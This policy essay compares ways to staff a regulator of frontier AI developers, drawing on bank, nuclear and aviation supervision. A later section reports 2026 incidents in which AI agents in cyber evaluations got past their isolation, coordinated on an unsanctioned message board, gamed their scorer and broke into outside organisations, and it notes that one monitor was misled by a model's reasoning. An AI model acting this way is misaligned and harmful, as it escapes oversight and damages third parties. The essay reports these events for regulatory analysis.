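Wills proposes a law forbidding certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepts supervision. Supervisors would start by receiving regular reports on the developer's work, safety measures and test results. They could ask for more information if something worried them, interview employees at any level and sit in on internal meetings. At first they would mainly pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they later found a serious danger, they could delay a release, order changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

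Wills prefers supervision to a detailed rulebook because AI changes quickly and many of the worst risks are still speculative. Officials who write strict rules now may forbid harmless work and miss the real danger, while supervisors can learn first and use their powers later. The drawback is that supervisors may spend years on friendly terms with a company before they first have to refuse it something.

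In the full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills would allow supervision only if no other kind of regulation could achieve the goal, the goal outweighs the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision can achieve it. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. The third is the hardest to be sure of, because examiners at the largest US banks had access and authority and still let serious problems continue.

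Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, also wants oversight of whole companies. He argues that many of the worst risks come from decisions about how to set up a training run, which a company may make long before it has a model to test. He wants a few outsiders at each company at all times, reading its internal chat, looking through logs and asking to speak to executives. A risk-domain team could also inspect training decisions, but it would have to know when the company was making them.

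### Dedicated teams and permanent desks

Advocates of bank-style oversight for AI usually want it to be continuous and dedicated. Continuous oversight means the regulator receives information all the time, through frequent reports, automatic alerts and regular meetings, not only when a new model is due. Dedicated oversight means the same people follow one company long enough to learn how it works.

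A regulator can monitor companies continuously without having an expert on each one. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices US stockbrokers under government supervision, uses software to check reports of every trade for signs of manipulation. This works because the reports all arrive in the same format. A developer's reasons for shortening a safety test don't come in a standard format, so somebody has to ask the developer about them.

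Dedicated teams are expensive, which is why few industries have them. They make the most sense where a failure would do great damage, conditions change quickly, and the companies are complicated and few in number. Frontier AI fits this description, with perhaps three to six US companies at the forefront. Comparisons with nuclear power and banking need some caution, though, because their close supervision may be partly due to the politics that followed famous disasters.

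The case for stationing examiners permanently at the company is weaker. British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices, and most of the evidence at an AI developer is in documents, logs and messages that an examiner could read remotely. But an examiner who needs access to a model's weights to study its internals should probably go to the company, because a second copy on a government computer would give thieves another target.

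### A blueprint with both kinds of team

The most detailed plan is Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which the advocacy group published in August 2026. It would cover any developer that has begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would have to publish a safety framework covering five risks:

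- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
- cyberattacks
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation
- autonomy, which includes loss of control

The government would set minimum standards for these frameworks. It would then check whether each developer followed its own framework, which the group calls compliance, and whether the framework met the standards, which the group calls adequacy. A company that followed a weak framework could pass the compliance check but fail the adequacy check.

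Federal evaluation teams would test the models, and a dedicated oversight team for each developer, like the Federal Reserve's teams at the largest banks, would examine its safety practices. The group wants both because each can expose problems the other would miss. Testing can reveal that a model has crossed a danger threshold and the company has done nothing about it, and examiners can find that the company never ran the tests it promised.

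The group expects the government to have enough skill for this work but perhaps not enough staff as the number of developers and models grows. It therefore allows for private firms, called independent verification organizations, to take over some compliance checks in three phases:

| Phase | Who examines each risk at a developer |
|---|---|
| One | The government alone |
| Two | The government and a private firm that the developer chooses |
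| Three | One private firm that the developer chooses and one that the government assigns |

Work would move to private firms only in subjects where an official had certified that enough qualified firms existed. The government would always judge adequacy itself, do a share of the examinations and impose any penalties. Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no private firm could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. The fund resembles the one in the Gujarat pollution trial, but the plants in that trial did not choose their auditors.

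The third phase could undo some of the benefit of the company teams. The government would accredit private firms one risk at a time, so a developer might have several firms examining it, each for a single risk. If the government's own team shrank as these firms took over, fewer people would notice that the same overworked managers were responsible for both a cyber fault and a biological one. The government should therefore assign at least one person to follow the whole company as part of its permanent share of examinations.

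### A fictional year at Unicorn AI

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario*, by Morgan Plummer, is a fictional account of the plan in operation at a company called Unicorn AI. Plummer does not present it as a forecast, but it is useful because it assigns tasks and deadlines that the blueprint leaves open.

Unicorn is the twelfth company to come under the law. It files its safety framework within 60 days, and a few weeks later the regulator begins placing a team of 10 to 12 examiners at its offices. The examiners can see Unicorn's test results, its internal red team's reports, and records of who raised which concerns with whom. They have no say in research plans or product decisions. After two years they know which of Unicorn's tests are rigorous, and the examiner-in-charge would notice if a test that used to take six weeks now took two.

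Forty-five days before Unicorn wants to start using a new model internally, it notifies the government through this team. Different officials then come from a national laboratory to test the model. They work in groups, each of which tests one risk domain at every developer. They use their own tools on a version of the model without its safeguards, to learn what it can do if the safeguards fail. They have 30 days, and if they find nothing, Unicorn may start using the model.

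The evaluators get further on cyberattack tasks than Unicorn's staff did, which puts the model above a threshold that Unicorn had placed it just below. Unicorn thinks its existing safeguards are enough, but the evaluators disagree. The examiner-in-charge sends Unicorn a letter, which it has seven days to answer. Unicorn offers to test the model's cyber skills harder, repeat its own evaluation and add safeguards. It does not use the model in the meantime, because its own framework requires it to wait. The regulator later requires every developer to follow a minimum method for cyber tests.

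This mixed structure divides the work sensibly. Specialists judge the model, and resident examiners check whether Unicorn keeps its promises. The blueprint also has a good rule that development or deployment stops until somebody resolves any disagreement over whether a safeguard is adequate.

The story omits the harder case, in which the examiner-in-charge agrees with the company. The cyber specialists found the problem, but the examiner-in-charge, who heads the company team, sends the letter. At the New York Fed, Silva was in a similar position when he disagreed with Segarra about Goldman Sachs. The plan would be safer if the evaluators could send their own findings to headquarters and the examiner-in-charge could comment on them but not withhold them.

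The timetable would also put pressure on the examiner-in-charge. If the evaluators start on the day of the notice and use all 30 days, Unicorn's reply is due on day 37 at the earliest. That leaves eight days before the planned launch to repeat the evaluation and install new safeguards. A six-week test would not fit in that time, so the company would have a strong reason to ask the examiner-in-charge, whom it sees every day, for a quicker solution.

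The 30-day limit protects developers from indefinite delay, but a short-staffed evaluation team could run out of time and let a dangerous model through. The evaluators in the story can ask in writing for more time if they have a reason, and a staff shortage should count as one.

The resident team also checks Unicorn's quarterly reports on how much of its research it has automated. The team files its own estimate each quarter, and a large gap between the two estimates would prompt questions. Like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, this would discourage false reporting, but only if the examiners collected some of the data themselves, since two estimates based on the same company spreadsheet would agree even if the spreadsheet were wrong.

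### Bills in Congress

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three bills before Congress in December 2026 would create a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department. All three would set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on who would do the testing.

| Bill | Who would test models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
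| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | A developer would need approval for each advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | The government could block dangerous models but would set no binding safety standards |

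Only the SAFE AI Act would put government staff inside the companies. These staff would test models both before developers used them internally and before release, which would help with the danger Leicht describes. But the embedded evaluators could be either a permanent team for each developer or cyber specialists who move between companies. If the embedded staff only tested models, the regulator would still need examiners to look at the company's conduct.

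Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, which would give the regulator time to recruit. Don Beyer, one of its sponsors, was still asking experts for comments when the group released an outline in November, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, had praised a similar idea three months earlier. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted the law to require them. His bill keeps the monitoring independent but assigns it to private organizations.

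Supporters think private verifiers would be quicker and more skilled than a government agency. A June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have required every large developer to hire at least one verifier licensed by CAISI. Rep. Trahan's office (2026) argued that private organizations are inherently more agile than a federal regulator. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects the FRONTIER Act to create a market that attracts former AI company engineers and insurance industry veterans.

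A private firm can pay more than the civil service and hire faster. But a developer that chooses its verifier can choose a lenient one, as the industrial plants in Gujarat did before the trial. Government staff don't have to win the developer's business, although they may hope to work for it later.

The White House has moved towards private auditors without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The developers will therefore be working with private firms before any of these bills could take effect.

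### Outside examiners and an industry body

Leicht also wants private organizations to do the work, but he would put them inside the companies permanently. He thinks the government lacks the experts and that several departments are fighting over control of AI policy. If one department built a team and then lost, the team's expertise might be wasted, whereas an outside organization could work for whichever department won. CAISI's troubles in 2026 make this a reasonable worry.

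He also thinks government officials inside private companies would be too intrusive, and points to the Chinese Communist Party's presence in Chinese firms. His examiners would have no power of their own and would report to the government, which would then decide whether to act. This would limit the harm a biased examiner could do, but it would also let officials ignore a warning, for example to avoid a quarrel with a large company.

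Leicht's most doubtful argument is that outside evaluators already get on well with the companies' safety teams. He jokes that the same teams would walk out on government experts. But cultural capture also begins with good relations. Leicht accepts this and replies that evaluators could be tougher once the government guaranteed their access. They would then no longer fear being shut out, but they would still want to stay on good terms with the companies. Beim found that wish among New York Fed examiners, whose access was never in doubt.

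The industry could also set up its own supervisor. People in Washington have discussed a "FINRA for AI", in which developers would agree on minimum standards and use intermediaries to prove their compliance to the government. Leicht reports that many observers expect such a body either never to be created or to have little power to enforce its standards, partly because members sceptical about safety could weaken them. He would still accept the body as the employer of his examiners if the government guided it.

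Some AI companies also support placing outsiders on their premises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law that would put evaluators inside AI labs. Anthropic has also proposed testing AI on the model of the FAA. That model doesn't settle whether to organize staff by company or by risk domain, because the FAA combines company offices, subject specialists and delegation to manufacturers. An AI regulator that copied only the delegation would depend heavily on the developers' staff.

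### Secrets, discretion and scope

Examiners who can read a developer's files are targets for bribery and hacking, which Wills lists among the drawbacks of supervision. A regulator can reduce this risk by doing the most sensitive work at the company and taking few copies off site. It could also exclude material it seldom needs, such as the details of training algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

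Resident examiners know a great deal about one company but have no rival's secrets to pass on until they rotate to another. Evaluators who test the same subject at every company know less about each one, but they can compare them all, which would make them very attractive to a competitor. Rules on job moves should therefore cover evaluators as well as resident examiners. US bank regulators left the same gap by not extending their cooling-off rule to the leaders of horizontal examinations.

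Wills also concedes that officials with wide discretion may act arbitrarily, and that companies may not know what the officials expect of them. Some proposals limit the most drastic powers. Americans for Responsible Innovation would let an emergency order lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Under the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order, and Congress would receive a copy, according to Rep. Trahan's office (2026).

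The best reply to this objection is that the US government already uses such discretion, with fewer limits. It published no criteria for its June 2026 order against Fable 5, and a law with deadlines and hearings would be more predictable. But while a judge can overturn an unfair order, court review does little to check an examiner's everyday choices, such as a decision not to look into something, which nobody can appeal.

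Supervisors may also take on more and more subjects, leaving too little time for the most serious risks. Wills would limit them to those risks and leave other problems to other regulators. The unsigned proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would place a dedicated federal team at each leading developer, with full access to its facilities and models. It would limit the teams to national security and bar them from involvement in content moderation or business decisions.

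The regulator's scope would be hard to limit. The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation lists harmful manipulation among its five risks and gives foreign influence campaigns as an example. Checking for those campaigns could easily turn into a dispute about political speech. The regulator could also add new risks but not remove any of the original five, so the list is more likely to grow than shrink. As a safeguard, the whole system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

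### Cost and scarce experts

Resident teams of 10 to 12 at each of 12 developers, the number in the Unicorn story, would require 120 to 144 examiners before the regulator hired anyone to test models. The UK institute has just over 100 technical staff. If each examiner cost an assumed $300,000 a year, including overheads, the resident teams would cost between $36 million and $43 million a year, about four times AP's figure for the US centre's entire budget.

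The larger teams would be much harder to staff than to fund. Fees of around $3.6 million per developer would pay for them, and these companies each spend at least $100 million a year on training. The teams would need 144 people who understand frontier AI and would accept a government salary. Wills thinks some would come for the chance to make decisions in the public interest. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests placing the work in a national laboratory, which can use special hiring and pay rules.

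Examiners would also need some methods that don't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology criticized a proposed federal framework for relying on undeveloped methods for its severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits. A regulator could begin with smaller teams and have its first evaluators develop tests that all its company teams could then use.

The developers could also hire the best examiners away. Someone who has spent two years learning how a developer's safeguards fail is valuable to that developer and its rivals. Long cooling-off periods would slow this, but they would also discourage people from joining the regulator, particularly in a field where skills go out of date quickly. Paying former examiners for part of that period would make the rule easier to accept but would add to the cost.

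### Wills's safeguards against capture

Capture is the objection that applies most directly to company teams. In the full article, Wills lists eight measures against it. Americans for Responsible Innovation and Leicht each adopt some of them:

| Measure on Wills's list | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Leicht |
|---|---|---|
| Move supervisors to another company at least every five years | Yes, with no fixed period | Yes, with no fixed period |
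| Do the work away from the company | No, examiners work on site | No, examiners work on site |
| Make supervisors wait several years before joining a company they oversaw | Limits on job moves, with no fixed period | No |
| Examine one issue at several companies | Partly, through evaluators who test one subject at every developer | No |
| Give several agencies overlapping responsibility | Partly, with two examiners for each risk in later phases | Partly, with several evaluation organizations |
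| Have other organizations review the supervisors | Yes, GAO reviews before the law expires | Yes, government oversight |
| Hire people with different outlooks | No | No |
| Appoint a devil's advocate | No | No |

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would give its resident examiners at least as much access as the other plans would, but it has no rules on rotation or job moves. The July version of the FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers and would have GAO report every year on whether they remained independent of the developers.

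Both plans would rotate examiners, perhaps because a rotation rule is easy to write. The evidence from inspectors better supports having a second person check the work. Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan comes closest, because any large difference between two examiners' findings at the same developer would trigger a review. In the plan's first phase, however, the government would be the only examiner, so the resident team and the evaluators would have to check each other, even though they would rarely be answering the same question.

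Hiring people with different outlooks may matter more in AI than in banking. The experts available to a regulator or a private verifier tend to come either from the developers or from a small community that has worried about AI for years. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that regards AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity. Such ties don't make a test result wrong, but a team drawn entirely from that movement could share blind spots as easily as a team of former OpenAI engineers. Neither rotation nor a cooling-off period would correct those blind spots.

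## What the cases share, and a staffing plan worked through

Most of the American proposals borrow from older regulators, whose arrangements differ a good deal. The table compares those regulators and the UK institute. The EU's AI Office and New York's DIGIT are too new to have a documented failure.

| Regulator | Grouping | Location | Length of posting | Who decides | Main documented failure | Remedy or later change |
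|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCC, large banks | Company teams, with lead experts across banks | Mostly inside the banks | 5 years for a team's head, 10 for leaders of its smaller groups | Head of the company team | Complaints at Wells Fargo not followed up | Written reasons for dropping a finding |
| Federal Reserve, largest banks | Company teams and a cross-bank committee | Increasingly the Fed's own offices | 5 years for team managers | The committee, on ratings | Deference at the New York Fed | Central approval of ratings, channels for dissent |
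| ECB | Joint team for each bank, with separate risk experts and inspectors | Supervisors' offices, with inspection visits | 3–5 years for a team's coordinator | The ECB's boards | Heavy reliance on national supervisors' staff | Risk experts pooled in one department |
| NRC | Residents by plant, visiting specialists by subject | On site, with visits | Up to 7 years | A panel, for serious faults | Corrosion missed at Davis-Besse | Inspection hours for such corrosion, reduced in 2026 |
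| FDA, drug review | By disease, with separate specialist offices | FDA offices | No posting to a company | Head of the division or office | Slow response to safety staff's warnings | Power to require studies after approval |
| FAA, airlines | Company offices, with engineers by subject elsewhere | FAA offices, usually near the airline | No fixed limit | Company office, within the engineers' directives | Overdue Southwest planes kept flying | Managers' approval of disclosures, national audits |
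| UK AI Security Institute | Risk-domain teams | The institute's offices | No posting to a company | The developer | Access to Mythos 5.1 lost for a time | None in law |

None of the older regulators groups all its staff by company. The FDA comes closest to a pure structure of the other kind.

In most of the cases, somebody at the regulator knew about the problem before it did its full damage. Examiners had the Wells Fargo complaints, safety staff had the figures on Bextra, and a supervisor knew about Southwest's planes. Their knowledge didn't lead to a decision in time, whether they worked in company teams or in divisions grouped by subject. Davis-Besse and the 737 MAX are exceptions, because the staff who had the evidence were not the specialists who could have judged it. Better links between the two groups would have helped more in those cases.

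The pattern partly reflects how people investigate failures. After a disaster, investigators search the files for a warning and usually find one, but nobody counts the similar warnings that no disaster followed. The cases are still good evidence that regulators often fail to use what they know, though they only weakly support the claim that regulators already know most of what they need.

Where regulators work explains less than critics of resident examiners expect. The FDA's neuroscience staff didn't work from Biogen's offices, and the NRC officials who let Davis-Besse keep running worked at headquarters.

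Who has the final say seems to matter more. Officials responsible for a company or product won disputes with specialists at the New York Fed, at the FAA over the MAX's rudder cables and at the FDA over aducanumab. These disputes became public because the specialists lost, so specialists probably lose less often than these cases suggest. The FAA's airworthiness directives and the NRC's colour ratings give the regulator's team for a company less room to overrule specialists, but both depend on engineers understanding the dangers well.

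### Sixty staff and six developers

A hypothetical regulator can show what the choice of structure changes. It has 60 staff and oversees six developers across the five risks in the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation. Its staff is larger than the EU's safety unit was in mid-2026 and smaller than the UK institute's technical staff. Six developers is also realistic, since five had testing agreements with the US centre in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

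Six developers and five risks make 30 combinations, such as cyber risk at Google. The regulator has 60 staff besides the director, or two for each combination. Organized by company, they form six teams of ten, with two people per risk on each team. Organized by risk domain, they form five teams of twelve, with two people per developer on each team.

The same two people could therefore examine cyber risk at Google under either plan. In a company team, they report to a manager responsible for knowing Google, who keeps the whole file but has to ask five other teams how Google compares. In a risk-domain team, they report to the head of cyber, who sees results from all six developers, but Google's file is split into five parts and nobody is required to read them together.

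A mixed plan could have six company teams of four, five risk-domain teams of seven and a director, which also makes 60. Four people can't cover five risks in depth, so each company team would concentrate on examination. It would keep the developer's file, read the developer's internal records, check whether the developer had kept its promises and ask for specialists when needed. The regulator would have 35 specialists instead of 60. It would also have eleven team heads, and any of the 30 pairs of company lead and risk head might disagree.

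The loss of specialists matters most when a developer is about to release a model. Suppose a thorough cyber test takes one specialist four months, and several specialists can divide the work evenly. The two cyber specialists in a company team would need two months. A risk-domain team of twelve could assign four people to each test, finish in one month, and run three such tests at once. The mixed plan's team of seven could also finish one test in a month, but a second developer releasing a model at the same time would have to wait. A company team would miss a 30-day limit like the one in the Unicorn story unless other teams lent it people.

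The number of developers changes these results. The table keeps the mixed plan's division into 24 company staff, 35 specialists and a director.

| | 3 developers | 6 developers | 12 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of developer and risk | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| People per combination, company or risk-domain teams | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Size of each company team | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Months for a company team to finish a cyber test | 1 | 2 | 4 |
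| Size of each risk-domain team | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Mixed plan: size of each company team | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Mixed plan: specialists per combination | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

With three developers, company teams do well. Each has four people per risk, enough to meet a one-month deadline, and only three teams are needed to compare the whole industry. Risk-domain teams gain less from comparison because there are only three developers, and they still need to combine five reports to get a picture of one developer.

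With twelve developers, a company team has one person per risk and no cover. If one post in ten is empty at any time because of leave or resignations, the chance that a team can cover all five risks is

0.9⁵ = 59%

About five of the twelve teams would therefore have a gap on any given day. With six developers and two people per risk, the chance is 95%. A risk-domain team of twelve with one empty post still has eleven people who know the subject and can share the work. More generally, company teams can cover every risk only if

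staff ÷ developers ≥ number of risks

This regulator reaches that limit at twelve developers. Any more would leave some teams with no specialist at all in at least one risk.

The mixed plan would also be short of staff with twelve developers. If each developer released two models a year, the seven cyber specialists would have 24 tests to run and time for only 21. The director could keep teams of four for the six most important developers and leave the others to the risk-domain teams, much as the Federal Reserve gives its closest attention to the largest banks. But when a smaller developer grew, the regulator would have to form a company team for it early, or repeat the slow handover at Silicon Valley Bank.

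### The 2026 break-ins under each structure

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. The AI agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online, and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, went to OpenAI's offices to find out why. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and the attack grew out of their attempts to trick the software that scored them.

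Several groups at OpenAI had seen part of the problem. In late May an internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The leaders of the response didn't grasp the significance of the message board, and the tests resumed. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its tests.

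OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and Anthropic then searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its models had broken into outside organizations. Irregular, a start-up that tests models for several developers, had built the test environments, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Neither company had known, and the two victims Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed the break-ins. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth case, from January, which its staff found in August while collecting records for METR.

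Other developers had used the same tester. According to CTV News, Meta said a misconfiguration by Irregular had let a Meta model hack another company. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that OpenAI models had also compromised outside organizations during Irregular's tests. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May.

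A company team at OpenAI would have had the best chance of noticing its weak test controls. Different people had dealt with the sighting in May, the alert in June and the outage in July, and a team that followed all three could have asked whether they had the same cause. It would have had about six weeks between the first sighting and the attack. But OpenAI's own staff had better access and didn't make the connection in time, and JPMorgan's examiners overlooked more obvious signals in the bank's routine reports. The team would also have needed somebody who understood why messages between supposedly isolated agents were dangerous.

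A cyber specialist who came only to measure a model's hacking skill would have had little reason to inspect the developer's test systems. A specialist assigned to inspect them could have checked whether a supposedly isolated machine could reach the internet. That check would probably have exposed Irregular's error, because the connection was open. It might not have caught OpenAI's problem, because OpenAI had blocked direct access and its agents exploited flaws to get around the block.

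Risk-domain teams would have been better at finding the pattern across developers. If Google's company team had found the open connection in May, the team could have made Google close it and considered the matter finished. A cyber team would have had a reason to ask the other five developers about theirs. Company teams could also have told each other, but only after someone realized that the fault lay with a shared contractor. The known cases date back to January, so an early warning could have prevented several of them. Disclosure was also uneven. Irregular told Sabin that it had notified the developers in late July, but Google didn't publicly confirm its cases until 18 September.

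Nobody would have been responsible for Irregular itself. It isn't a frontier developer, so it would have had no company team, and its name would have appeared in several developers' files. The simplest solution is to make the head of cyber responsible for contractors that several developers use.

### Who owns a break-in by an AI agent

These events were cyberattacks, but no person had ordered the agents to attack those organizations, so they fall between the cyber and loss-of-control teams.

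Anthropic's change of mind shows why both teams should take part. In July it considered its cases closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but in its September assessment it concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and been too ready to believe they were in a simulation. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model continued to attack until the evidence was unambiguous. Working alone, a cyber team might have closed the case once Irregular cut off internet access, while a loss-of-control team might have studied the model's reasoning and paid too little attention to the open connection.

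Three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, have since jointly defined a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules, security or oversight. The attack on Hugging Face fits this definition, which appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The guidance is voluntary, and its ten practices include notifying the government. The definition should help staff recognize such an event, but a regulator still has to decide who leads the response.

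With company teams, the head of the OpenAI team would lead the investigation and could assign two cyber specialists and two people who study loss of control. That team would be about the size of METR's, which had three people on site for six days and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 transcripts. But for Irregular's error, several company teams would each investigate the same contractor. With risk-domain teams, the director would have to choose between the head of cyber and the head of loss of control. The mixed plan reasonably has the company lead run cases confined to one developer and the head of cyber run cases that involve a shared contractor. Neither should be able to close a case until the heads of both cyber and loss of control agree.

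No structure would have guaranteed that the regulator heard about the attack. A California official said it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under the state's AI law, according to Mission Local. LawAI said it was far from clear whether the attack triggered the reporting laws in California, New York or Illinois. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal research model did most of the damage, and it is unclear how far the EU's law covers unreleased models. Examiners with continuous access to OpenAI's records could have learned of the attack without a report.

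The terms of access also affect what investigators can find. OpenAI chose the dates for METR to cover, which left out the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. It could also remove non-public information from the published findings. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. Its investigators stood by their conclusions but acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. With legal powers, METR would not have needed an invitation, but the example of the New York Fed's examiners suggests it might still have been somewhat cautious.

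### Where the older cases fit AI poorly

Knowledge of a particular AI model soon goes out of date. In Anthropic's simulation of one of the break-ins, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The weaknesses in Anthropic's test arrangements lasted longer, affecting four models over several months. Posting lengths from banking and nuclear power may therefore suit staff who examine a company's conduct, but the specialists who test its models will need frequent retraining.

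The small number of developers makes company teams affordable, but it also makes their results harder to compare. Researchers needed thousands of inspections to tell a lenient inspector from a well-run plant. If one of six company teams reports twice as many faults as the others, the cause could be the developer, the team or chance, and the regulator has only five other teams to compare it with. Developers also share contractors, so their failures may coincide.

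Rotation and cooling-off periods work less well when there are few firms. If there were three leading developers and examiners moved every four years, an examiner would start on the third in the ninth year and would then have confidential information about all three. A specialist in a risk-domain team might know as much within a year. A cooling-off rule that barred former staff from working for any developer they had examined would bar that specialist from all the leading employers in the field.

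Measures of safety are also unsettled. In the 2009 stress test, supervisors gave 19 banks the same scenarios and compared their capital in dollars, but AI regulators have no agreed unit for a model's tendency to escape a test. Anthropic said its pre-release checks had not warned it of such serious misbehaviour, and called the design of representative tests an open research problem. One of its new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the model's targets as simulated. CAISSI is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from AI. For now, two competent teams could reach different conclusions about a model even if neither has become lenient. This weakens the case for ranking developers but strengthens the case for pooling specialists, because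 they have to develop the tests before anyone can use them.

Banks also pay more than their regulators, but the pay gap at the leading AI companies is extreme. Suppose one in five of the invented regulator's staff left each year, independently. The chance that both people covering a given risk at a given developer would leave in the same year is 4%, so with 30 such pairs the regulator would lose both members of a pair about once a year. In a company team, the other eight people would still know the developer, but the team would have to borrow or recruit new experts. In a risk-domain team, ten people would still know the subject, and two of them could begin learning about the developer from its files. They would miss some things the files leave out, such as which managers give unreliable answers. But a cyber expert can probably learn about a company faster than a company examiner can learn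 to attack a model, so large pay gaps favour keeping the scarcest experts together.
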